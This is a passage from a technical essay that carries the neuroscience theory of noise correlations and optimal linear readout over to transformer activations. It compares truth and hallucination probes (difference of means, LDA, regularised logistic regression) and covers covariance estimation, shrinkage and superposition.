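Information also has to survive the noise that later stages add. Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, compared populations that encode the same amount of information but have differently shaped noise. Suppose the first layer has information I_x, and the second would have I_η if the first layer were noiseless. With linear responses, the most that can reach the second layer is

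I_y = I_x / (1 + I_x/I_η).

A population reaches this maximum if all its noise lies along the signal, as with pure information-limiting correlations. It also does so if its noise covariance is proportional to that of the noise added later (expressed in terms of the first layer's responses).

The table applies this to three invented pairs of neurons, all with δ = (4, 2) and a squared d′ of 8. The last two columns show the squared d′ that remains after adding independent noise to each neuron's response.

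| Noise in the first layer | Squared d′ at first | After added variances of 1 and 1 | After added variances of 3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 2.5 each, correlation 0.8 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Variance 2.5 each, independent | 8 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Entirely along δ, variance 2.5 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The first pair loses the most because half of its squared d′ comes from a quiet mode, which a little added noise overwhelms. Independent noise is optimal when the added noise has the same shape, but not otherwise. Noise along δ is optimal in both cases. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that, for linear responses, this is true regardless of the connections and the later noise. Such noise also helped transmit information in simulations of neurons that fired only above a threshold.

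The comparison holds the first layer's information fixed. Adding information-limiting noise to an existing population does not increase the information that reaches the next linear layer. The theory does show that two populations can look equally informative to an experimenter and still pass on different amounts of information. An ideal decoder uses information in directions with very little noise, but that information may never reach the circuits that control behaviour.

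### Evidence for a near-ideal readout

Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the most influential features of neural population responses for information encoding*, argue that the readout is close to optimal. They analysed recordings from four monkeys performing three tasks, with neurons in area MT or the prefrontal cortex. They split d′ into two factors. One is the length of δ, which they call the population signal. The other, the projected precision, is high when δ points along quiet noise modes:

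d′ = |δ| × √(Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance of the i-th noise mode, θᵢ is its angle to δ, and the sum runs over all modes.

To separate population signal and projected precision from average correlation and overall activity, they repeatedly drew random sets of trials from each recording, which differed slightly in every feature by chance. They kept the sets in which all features but one stayed near their usual values, and checked whether performance varied with the remaining one. In the first monkey, changes in population signal went with a 1.41% change in behavioural performance, and changes in projected precision with a 0.56% change. Average correlation had no significant effect. Results were broadly similar in the other animals, although overall activity also predicted performance in one.

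Average correlation and projected precision tended to move in opposite directions. Nogueira and colleagues therefore suggest that earlier studies, including Ni and colleagues (2018), linked average correlation to performance because they had not held precision constant.

The formula almost directly implies that the two factors predict decoding accuracy, so the behavioural result is more important. If later circuits used weights very different from an ideal decoder's, other features should have predicted behavioural performance better. But a larger difference between average responses helps almost any sensible readout, and the recordings contained only between two and about 50 units. The effects on behaviour were also small. Groups of ten neurons gave similarly small effects in a simulation with an ideal readout of 1,000 neurons, so the data are compatible with an ideal readout but don't rule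 out a moderately good one.

### From one neuron to the animal's choice

A sharper test uses the choice correlation, which *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* defines as the correlation between one neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, across trials with the same stimulus. If the animal's estimate is a weighted sum of responses with weights w, the choice correlation of neuron k is

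Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / (σₖ√(wᵀΣw)),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the neuron's response and (Σw)ₖ is the k-th entry of Σw.

Most experiments record only an animal's choice between two options, so researchers measure the choice probability, the AUROC of a neuron's responses with those choices as the labels. For Gaussian noise, a choice correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.55.

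Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the relationship between choice probabilities, noise correlations and readout weights. An experimenter who knows the choice probabilities and noise correlations can in principle solve for the weights, but this requires the covariance of all the neurons the animal reads, which no experiment has measured.

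Pitkow, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, used a test that avoids the problem. For the ideal weights Σ⁻¹δ, the product Σw is simply δ, and the formula becomes

Cₖ = d′ₖ / d′,

where d′ₖ is the neuron's own d′ and d′ is the animal's. If the animal reads its neurons ideally, a neuron whose threshold is five times the animal's should have a choice correlation of 0.2. Experimenters can check this one neuron at a time. Noise added after the readout would lower all the choice correlations below this prediction by the same factor.

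The next table shows the test for three ways of reading the invented pair with a noise correlation of 0.8.

| Readout weights | Squared d′ | Choice correlations of neurons 1 and 2 | Values expected from an ideal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), ideal | 8.0 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.45 |
| (1, 0), neuron 1 only | 6.4 | 1.00, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| (2, 1), ignores correlations | 4.9 | 0.98, 0.91 | 1.15, 0.57 |

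Pitkow and colleagues applied the test to monkeys judging whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. Choice correlations were consistent with a near-ideal readout of a population with information-limiting correlations, both in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which process signals from the balance organs, and in MSTd, a cortical area that responds to self-motion. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends the test to nonlinear patterns, such as products of responses, and finds that monkeys make near-ideal use of these patterns in V1.

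A readout can pass the test without finely tuned weights. When shared noise along the signal direction dominates, Σw points nearly along δ for almost any reasonable weights w, so the choice correlations are close to the ideal values. A crude readout loses little information in such a population because there is little more to extract.

The table also shows why we can't tell from a choice correlation alone whether an animal uses a neuron. Under the second readout, neuron 2 has no influence on the choice, yet its choice correlation is 0.80 because it shares noise with neuron 1. Under the ideal readout, its weight is negative but its choice correlation is positive. The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) may be a real example. Pitkow and colleagues found especially large choice correlations there, even though the area does not appear to influence the monkeys' judgements of heading.

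Shared noise does not always fully explain choice probabilities. Some MSTd neurons prefer one direction of self-motion when the monkey relies on balance and the opposite direction when it relies on vision. During the visual task, these neurons tended to fire more when the monkey chose the direction opposite to their visual preference. In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu and colleagues found that simulations with selective readout explained the choice probabilities better than correlated noise alone, although noise probably contributed. They suggest that the brain reads each neuron according to its balance preference in both tasks, which would make these neurons count as evidence for the wrong direction in the visual task.

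The decision can also affect the sensory neurons through feedback. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* extends Haefner and colleagues' formula to include this feedback, which can produce a choice correlation in a neuron that did not contribute to the decision.

Switching off an area tests its influence more directly. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* combines choice correlations with the effects of switching off MSTd and VIP to estimate how much weight monkeys give each area. Even with both kinds of evidence, two opposite weightings fit the data under different assumptions about the noise correlations.

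## What plays the part of noise in a transformer?

Neuroscientists measure noise by repeating a stimulus, but this doesn't work for a transformer. The same text passed through the same weights gives the same activations, apart from rounding differences from the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The noise covariance of a single text is practically zero, so a linear readout could distinguish any two texts whose activations differ at all.

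A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each new token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. This random choice happens only after the model has computed its activations for the text so far.

Applying the theory of noise correlations therefore requires another source of variation for Σ. For probes, this is usually the variation among texts that share a label.

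### Variation among texts with the same label

If a researcher draws true and false statements at random from a large collection, each statement can serve as a trial. The formulas for the best weights and for d′ still hold. But topic, wording, length and negation determine the shape of the clouds, and the researcher chooses how much of each to include.

In a hypothetical model whose activations have only two coordinates, making a false statement true moves the activation by (2, 0), and changing the statement's topic from cities to translations moves it by (4, 4). Everything else adds independent variation with a variance of 1 to each coordinate. The table shows how well a probe can read truth from three sets of statements. In each set, the true and false statements have the same mix of topics.

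| Statements | Correlation between coordinates | Squared d′, best readout | Squared d′, δ as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All about cities | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% cities, 10% translations | 0.59 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Half cities, half translations | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The model and the effect of truth are the same in every row, so the d′ of a truth probe depends on both the model and the dataset. If a researcher uses the half-and-half set to read topic, truth becomes part of the noise and lowers the squared d′ for topic from 32 to 24.

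Neuroscientists also encounter this kind of variation when they change several features of a stimulus at once. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) analysed recordings from macaques that viewed objects of varying size and position against varying backgrounds in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*. They treated differences in position and background as variability when decoding size, and differences in size as variability when decoding position.

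Averaging over repeated showings of the same pattern to an animal can reduce the error from trial noise, because each showing gives a new error. Variation between texts can't be reduced this way, because a probe makes the same error when the same statement is run through the model again. Only a different text, such as a paraphrase, can provide new evidence.

Variation between texts can also distort δ itself. If translations make up 60% of the true statements in the example but only 40% of the false ones, the mean difference becomes (2.8, 0.8) instead of (2, 0), because it includes a fifth of the effect of topic. Collecting more statements in the same proportions won't correct this, whereas the random error that trial noise adds to an estimate of δ shrinks as trials accumulate.

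The variation is also organised by meaning. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that emphasised, for example, sensory properties or feelings. They measured how far, and in which direction, each word's activation moved from its position in the neutral sentence. The largest single direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance. The more concrete a word was, the less its movement tended to differ from the average direction, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41 in four models. The pattern of movements in one model also helped predict the pattern in another.

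These correlations are modest, so concreteness does not explain most of the differences between words. But they suggest that statements about abstract matters may spread out differently from statements about concrete ones. If so, a single Σ for all statements is only an approximation.

Tokens from the same text aren't independent trials either. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) found that activations at different positions in a text are correlated, and that these correlations extend further in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to abstract properties, such as topic, that stay the same over long stretches of text. If the average correlation between tokens were 0.1, 100 tokens from one text would estimate an average activation only as precisely as about nine independent tokens.

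### Sampling and injected noise

We can ask a model the same question many times with random sampling, as in an experiment with repeated trials, but its activations on the question are identical each time. Because these activations don't vary, the choice correlations described in the previous section are undefined for them. Activations differ only after the sampled answers diverge, and by then the model is processing different texts. A probe applied at the end of an answer may only be detecting what the model has already written.

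Researchers can also add noise directly to the activations. They then know its covariance exactly and can test whether a probe relies on low-noise directions. But the result depends on the noise they choose, which may not resemble the variation between texts.

Injected noise also isn't a neutral copy of the noise in a brain, because it does more than blur the activations, and the model can process it as information. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave four models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, either by adding Gaussian noise or by setting random entries to zero. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, every model was at least about 80% accurate, and two Qwen models reached 100%. The models could do this even when the noise was weak enough for them to answer simple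 questions about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy.

### Interference between features

Some of the variation within a class may come from how models store information. According to a common hypothesis, a model represents a feature of the text, such as a mention of France, by adding a particular vector to the residual stream. A space with n coordinates has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up a little of the other active features, which is called interference.

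In a large model, the overlap, or dot product, between two random directions is small. If we turn the axes so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√n, which is 1/64 for Llama 3.1 8B with its 4,096 coordinates.

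Many small overlaps can still add up. If k other features are active, each as strong as the one being read, their combined interference is typically about √(k/n) of the signal. With 4,096 coordinates, the interference is about 16% of the signal for 100 features and 49% for 1,000.

Interference is fixed for any one text, but it varies between texts because different features are active. If features vary independently, a feature with direction v adds its variance times vvᵀ to the covariance Σ. Σ therefore already includes interference, and the weights Σ⁻¹δ reduce it by giving less weight to the directions where it is strongest. They can't remove all of it if the varying features span the whole space.

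In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used this idea to model how well language models recall facts. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers automatically. In their account, a model recalls a fact when its signal rises above an interference floor of about 1/√N, where N is the effective number of dimensions for storing facts. The signal is stronger for facts that appear more often in the training data.

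They therefore predicted recall quality from an S-shaped function of the logarithm of the model's parameter count and the logarithm of the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function explained 60% of the variance in quality across 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, and 74% to 94% within single families of models.

Smith and colleagues also cite measurements from four families of models in which squared overlaps were about 1/d, as they would be for random directions, where d is the number of coordinates in the residual stream. If d is the effective number of dimensions, halving the interference floor requires four times as many coordinates. A model that wide would have about 33 times as many parameters, according to the relation between width and size that they cite.

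The good fit doesn't show that interference causes recall errors. Smith and colleagues measured the models' answers, not interference in their activations, and they call the account "superposition-inspired" rather than a derivation. Larger models might recall rarer facts simply because they can store more of them.

### How mixed are single neurons?

Several studies from 2026 found that single neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts less than many researchers had thought. These neurons are the internal units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer, not coordinates of the residual stream. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream.

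In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined the positive and negative activations of neurons in Qwen3-32B separately and called each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

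Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. But a neuron can serve unrelated purposes in different texts. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

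A probe applies the same weights to every text, so a neuron that is active for one reason in some texts and for another reason in others adds to the within-class variation, even if the two reasons never apply to the same text.

Other work suggests that a model depends on relatively few neurons at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. They also found that most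 neurons have one dominant function, though some have a mix of functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended this test to 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons.

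The residual stream of that largest model has only 5,376 coordinates, so the vectors that the 286,000 neurons add to it could not all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represented exactly one concept. These vectors can therefore interfere with one another in the residual stream, where most truth probes are trained. How much the overlap matters depends on whether the overlapping vectors represent related concepts.

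Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The paper argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even if researchers found a perfect set of features, the model would still write and read them through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. This can create connections between features that are useless or even harm the model's predictions.

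### Correlations depend on the axes

In the brain, each axis of the response space belongs to a physical cell. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such fixed meaning. We could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and the model would produce the same output. (Some models' normalisation steps need a small change first.)

A rotation R turns δ into Rδ and Σ into RΣRᵀ. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the information stays the same:

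(Rδ)ᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹(Rδ) = δᵀRᵀRΣ⁻¹RᵀRδ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Rotating the axes does change the correlations between pairs of coordinates, as the next table shows for the invented pair of neurons from the first section. The last column gives the squared d′ after trial shuffling.

| Axes turned by | Mean difference | Correlation | Squared d′ | Squared d′ after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (4.0, 2.0) | 0.80 | 8 | 8.0 |
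| 22.5° | (4.5, 0.3) | 0.69 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 45° | (4.2, −1.4) | 0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 67.5° | (3.4, −2.9) | −0.69 | 8 | 10.8 |
| 90° | (2.0, −4.0) | −0.80 | 8 | 8.0 |

At 22.5 degrees, shuffling lowers the information, so the correlation appears to help, but at 67.5 degrees it appears to harm. The clouds and the best readout are the same at every angle. Whether correlations between residual-stream coordinates help or harm therefore depends on the choice of axes. The sign rule and the average pairwise correlation also depend on that choice.

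The rotation doesn't change the noise modes, the angles between them and δ, or d′. It also doesn't change the accuracy of a difference-of-means probe, whose squared d′ is 4.9 in every row. Rescaling the coordinates by different amounts can change that probe's accuracy, but the best linear readout has the same d′ after any invertible linear change of coordinates.

Individual coordinates might still be special in practice, because training may not treat all directions alike. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) found that most coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B are strongly correlated from one layer to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and called this surprising for a space without preferred axes. But coordinates along any set of axes will be correlated in this way if what each layer adds to the stream is small compared with the total.

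MLP neurons are more like brain cells in this respect. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating their axes would change the computation. Pairwise correlations between MLP neurons are therefore meaningful in a way that correlations between residual-stream coordinates are not.

### A network that researchers can fully observe

Neuroscientists can record only some of a population's neurons, but researchers working with an open model can record every activation. Fernando and Guitchounts, for example, saved all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream at 64 points in the network. With a complete recording, researchers can calculate the information in the whole vector at a given point without extrapolating from a subset of its coordinates.

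The theorems about ceilings describe what happens as a population grows without limit, but a given model also has a fixed width, such as 4,096 residual stream coordinates. A researcher can train probes on random subsets of coordinates, but the results depend on the choice of axes. Comparing models of different widths doesn't solve the problem, because a wider model is a different network with different representations, not a larger sample from the same one.

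Data are also much easier to collect from a model. At the ratio of 25 trials per neuron from Kanitscheider and colleagues' simulations, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates would need about 102,000 texts, which a model can easily process. Finding enough varied and correctly labelled statements is harder, and 100,000 sentences made from a few templates would not be 100,000 independent examples.

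Experimenters can also control a model far more precisely than a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they can switch off any artificial neuron or set it to a chosen value. They can then run the same text with and without the change, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

Knowing exactly what was added to the stream is not enough to know how the later layers will use it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

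### The cloud as a shape

Σ doesn't capture features such as curvature or separate clusters, which may matter when the cloud consists of different texts. Manifold capacity, a measure from the study of neural populations, accounts for the cloud's whole shape. It treats all the responses that share a label as one object, called a manifold, and measures how easily a plane can separate such objects.

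To calculate it, imagine projecting the activations of two classes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. With enough dimensions, a plane can still separate the classes, but with too few, they overlap. The critical number of dimensions is N*, and the capacity is

α = 2/N*,

where 2 is the number of classes. A high capacity means that a readout needs few random dimensions to separate them. If N* is 20, for example, the capacity is 0.1. Slatton and colleagues interpret such measures as the number of neurons that a downstream reader needs. Their version for continuous variables showed that the size and position of objects become easier to read along the macaque's visual pathway.

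Rotating the axes leaves the capacity unchanged, because the subspace is random. Capacity doesn't require the clouds to be Gaussian or equal in shape. But unlike d′, it requires every item to fall on the correct side of the plane, so a few unusual or mislabelled texts can lower it considerably. Adding items can only raise N* or leave it unchanged, so capacities are comparable only for similar numbers of items. For 256 items with random labels, N* is about 128, so a probe with 4,096 coordinates could easily fit such labels on its training data.

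Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured manifold capacity in a model as it reasoned in writing. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 logical expressions, each with 31 operations on true and false values. The model got 254 of the final answers (99%) right when it worked through the steps, and 59% when it had to answer at once. They switched off random sampling, so all the variation came from differences between the expressions.

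For each operation, the expressions were divided by whether its result was true or false, and the capacity of those two classes was measured at layer 20. The capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then fell back. It rose again, though less, when a later operation required the result. The activations occupied an estimated ten or so dimensions throughout the reasoning. The same rise and fall in capacity appeared in a task with 256 written descriptions of applicants, in which the model had to decide who met a set of criteria.

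But a linear probe's accuracy stayed high long after the capacity had fallen. Chun and colleagues suggest that the model makes a result easily separable only while the result is needed, which keeps the number of dimensions in use small. Because accuracy levels off near 100%, though, a probe may remain accurate while the distance between the classes changes a lot. Squared d′ could reveal some of the same changes that capacity does.

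## Does a truth probe gain from modelling the covariance?

A probe that accounts for the covariance usually reads truth better than a difference-of-means probe when the new texts resemble the training texts, but it needs either a great many training examples or some constraint on the estimated covariance. The evidence comes from comparing three ways of choosing the weights. A difference-of-means probe uses δ, the difference between the class means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses Σ⁻¹δ, with δ and the covariance Σ both estimated from the training examples. Regularised logistic regression finds weights that make the training labels probable, with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and never calculates Σ.

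### Why the best weights tilt away from truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a scenario in which the covariance matters. A model represents truth and another feature along two directions that are not perpendicular. The other feature varies among both true and false statements. Logistic regression then doesn't find the truth direction, because it adjusts its weights to reduce interference from the other feature.

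The hypothetical two-coordinate model from the previous section illustrates this. Truth moves its activation by (2, 0), and a change of topic moves it by (4, 4). If the probe uses δ = (2, 0) as its weights, a change of topic moves the output twice as far as a change from false to true. When the statements are split evenly between the two topics, the best weights are proportional to (5, −4), which is 39 degrees away from the truth direction. These weights reduce the effect of topic on the output to 0.4 times that of truth and raise squared d′ from 0.8 to 2.2.

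Marks and Tegmark saw the tilt as a weakness, because they wanted to find the direction along which the model represents truth. Their alternative, the mass-mean probe, takes δ as that direction. To classify new statements from the same dataset, they multiplied δ by Σ⁻¹, which makes the probe identical to LDA. For statements from other datasets, where the covariance may differ, they used δ alone.

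They also showed that the corrected probe is equivalent to whitening the activations and then using the difference of means. Whitening rescales the activations so that their within-class variance is 1 in every direction, which also removes within-class correlations.

Logistic regression finds the LDA direction given enough Gaussian data, but it can find a different direction when data are limited. When there are fewer than about two examples per coordinate, a linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Logistic regression without a penalty then keeps increasing its weights, and their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, proved that penalising large outputs makes the weights point in the LDA direction instead when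 the data are Gaussian.

Probe researchers more often penalise the squared length of the weight vector (an L2 or ridge penalty). If the classes are balanced, a very strong penalty makes the weights point along δ. With a weak penalty and plenty of Gaussian data, they point along Σ⁻¹δ. Weakening the penalty therefore moves logistic regression from one of the other two probes towards the other.

In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested, difference-of-means probes and logistic regression were about equally accurate. But most tests used different datasets from the training ones, so they don't show how much modelling the covariance helps when the training and test text match. Each dataset also followed a fixed template and topic, which left less irrelevant variation to cancel.

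### How much the covariance adds

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured the gain from modelling the covariance in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, while HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial contain replies in conversations. They gave the models paired factual and false responses from these datasets instead of having the models generate their own. They trained each probe on the activations at the last token and tested it on held-out examples.

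The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The last column gives the squared d′ that would produce each average if the probe's scores were normally distributed.

| Readout | AUROC | Equivalent squared d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction after removing δ | 0.499 | 0 |
| δ alone | 0.834 | 1.9 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 | 3.0 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 | 3.9 |
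| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 | 4.3 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 | 5.5 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 | 1.3 |

The direction of δ accounted for less than 3% of the total variance in the activations, but the two classes were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. A probe that uses only this direction therefore separates the classes fairly well. Regularised logistic regression reaches nearly three times that probe's squared d′.

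The AUROC of 0.499 after removing δ follows almost entirely from the mathematics, so it is little evidence that the other directions are useless. Removing δ from every activation gives the two classes the same average, so every weighted sum also has the same average for both. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that the best linear predictor is then a constant. Removing a well-estimated δ would give an AUROC near 0.5 on any dataset, however much a probe could gain from the other directions.

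Those directions help by predicting the irrelevant variation along δ, which the probe can then subtract. In the two-coordinate model, the second coordinate has the same average for true and false statements, but it shows which topic a statement is about. The neuron described earlier that did not respond to the stimulus added information to a population in the same way. If the scores are bell-shaped, the rise in squared d′ from 1.9 to 5.5 means regularised logistic regression removes about two thirds of the variance along δ.

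The size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the table, because another comparison in the same paper gives a mean-difference method an AUROC of 0.893 on TruthfulQA, well above the score of about 0.82 for δ alone on that dataset. Differences in preprocessing may explain the gap, since rescaling the coordinates changes a mean-difference probe.

A nonlinear probe could also use differences between the covariances of the two classes, but Lee and colleagues found little sign of such information. On TruthfulQA, the variances of the 20 largest modes were very similar in the two classes, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The covariances could still differ, because modes with the same variances can point in different directions, as they do for the earlier pair of neurons whose noise correlation was 0.5 for one stimulus and −0.5 for the other. Better evidence is that a small neural network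 trained on the same activations had an AUROC within 0.002 of that of regularised logistic regression in all nine cases.

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from paired answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had written itself. They also tested logistic regression on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but it is unknown whether the signal is equally simple in larger models.

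### Estimating eight million numbers

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Lee and colleagues set aside a fifth of the TruthfulQA examples for testing, which left about 3,300 for training. This is fewer than the number of coordinates in any of the three models, so the estimated matrix had no inverse.

Even when there are enough examples to invert the estimated covariance, the inverse can be very inaccurate. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, describe a case with 3,072 coordinates and 20,000 examples. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimated variances of the modes would still range from about 0.37 to 1.94, because some directions vary less or more in the sample by chance. LDA divides by these estimates, so it gives the direction with the lowest estimated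 variance 2.7 times the weight it should have, and the direction with the highest about half the weight it should have.

The errors in all the modes add up. Let γ be the number of coordinates divided by the number of training examples, with equal numbers in each class, and let D be the best possible squared d′. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the squared d′ that LDA achieves on new examples is approximately

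(1 − γ)D² / (D + 4γ).

The factor 1 − γ comes from errors in the estimated covariance, and 4γ comes from errors in δ. The formula applies only when γ is below 1. It holds for any true covariance, because an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't affect LDA's accuracy.

The next table applies the formula to 4,096 coordinates with a best possible squared d′ of 5.5, about what regularised logistic regression reached. The second column shows how far the estimated variances would spread if every true variance were 1.

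| Training examples | Estimated variances | Squared d′ on new examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 to 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 to 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 to 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 to 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88 to 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.95 |

With 5,000 examples, LDA is much worse than a difference-of-means probe, which has a squared d′ of 1.9. LDA needs nearly 8,000 examples to match it, even though LDA's ideal weights are almost three times as good. A researcher comparing the two probes on a small dataset could wrongly conclude that the covariance contains nothing useful.

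Bhandari and colleagues measured how more training data affects probes on real activations. They asked three models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to tell whether the added word was right. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 1.22 million examples raised LDA's test AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen2.5 3B.

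The researchers sampled up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions and used each answer with both words, which produced the 1.22 million examples. For Llama, this gave about 400 examples per coordinate but only 6.5 different questions. The estimate of the covariance caused by differences between questions is therefore less certain than the number of examples suggests.

LDA was the best of the three linear probes in all three models. The table gives the AUROC on the TriviaQA questions that the researchers used to choose a layer for each probe.

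| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | LDA | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Logistic regression came second in the study by Bhandari and colleagues but first in the study by Lee and colleagues. Bhandari and colleagues had far more data, which helps LDA most, and they didn't tune the logistic regression penalty.

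The neural network's lead over LDA, which also held on the test questions, doesn't show that the model represents correctness itself nonlinearly. In Bhandari and colleagues' task, whether the added word is right depends on the combination of the word and the answer's correctness. A network can combine these two signals itself, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the model has already combined them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be combining them. Lee and colleagues found that a network adds nothing, but their task was different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

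### Shrinkage, penalties and projections

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance Σ̂ with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix T:

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αT.

The simpler matrix T might, for example, give every direction the same variance. When α is 0, the estimate is unchanged, and when α is 1, T replaces it. Averaging the two raises the smallest estimated variances, so their directions no longer get enormous weights. It also reduces some real differences in noise between directions, so too much shrinkage loses the benefit of modelling the covariance.

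The widely used Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues found that LDA with this shrinkage closed 73% of the gap in AUROC between δ alone and regularised logistic regression. They conclude that most of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating the covariance, not a more complex signal. The remaining 27% could arise because the activations are not Gaussian, or because Ledoit–Wolf optimises α for the accuracy of the matrix and not of the probe.

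With the full training sets of Bhandari and colleagues, the Ledoit–Wolf method gave an α below 0.0001, and shrinkage made almost no difference. They also tried an α of 1 with a simpler matrix that kept each coordinate's variance but set all the correlations to zero. The AUROC then ranged from 0.52 to 0.65 across models and layers, compared with 0.61 to 0.77 for ordinary LDA. So modelling the correlations helped more than modelling each coordinate's variance alone.

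An L2 penalty works in much the same way as shrinkage. For a linear probe fitted by least squares, a penalty of strength λ gives weights proportional to

(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ,

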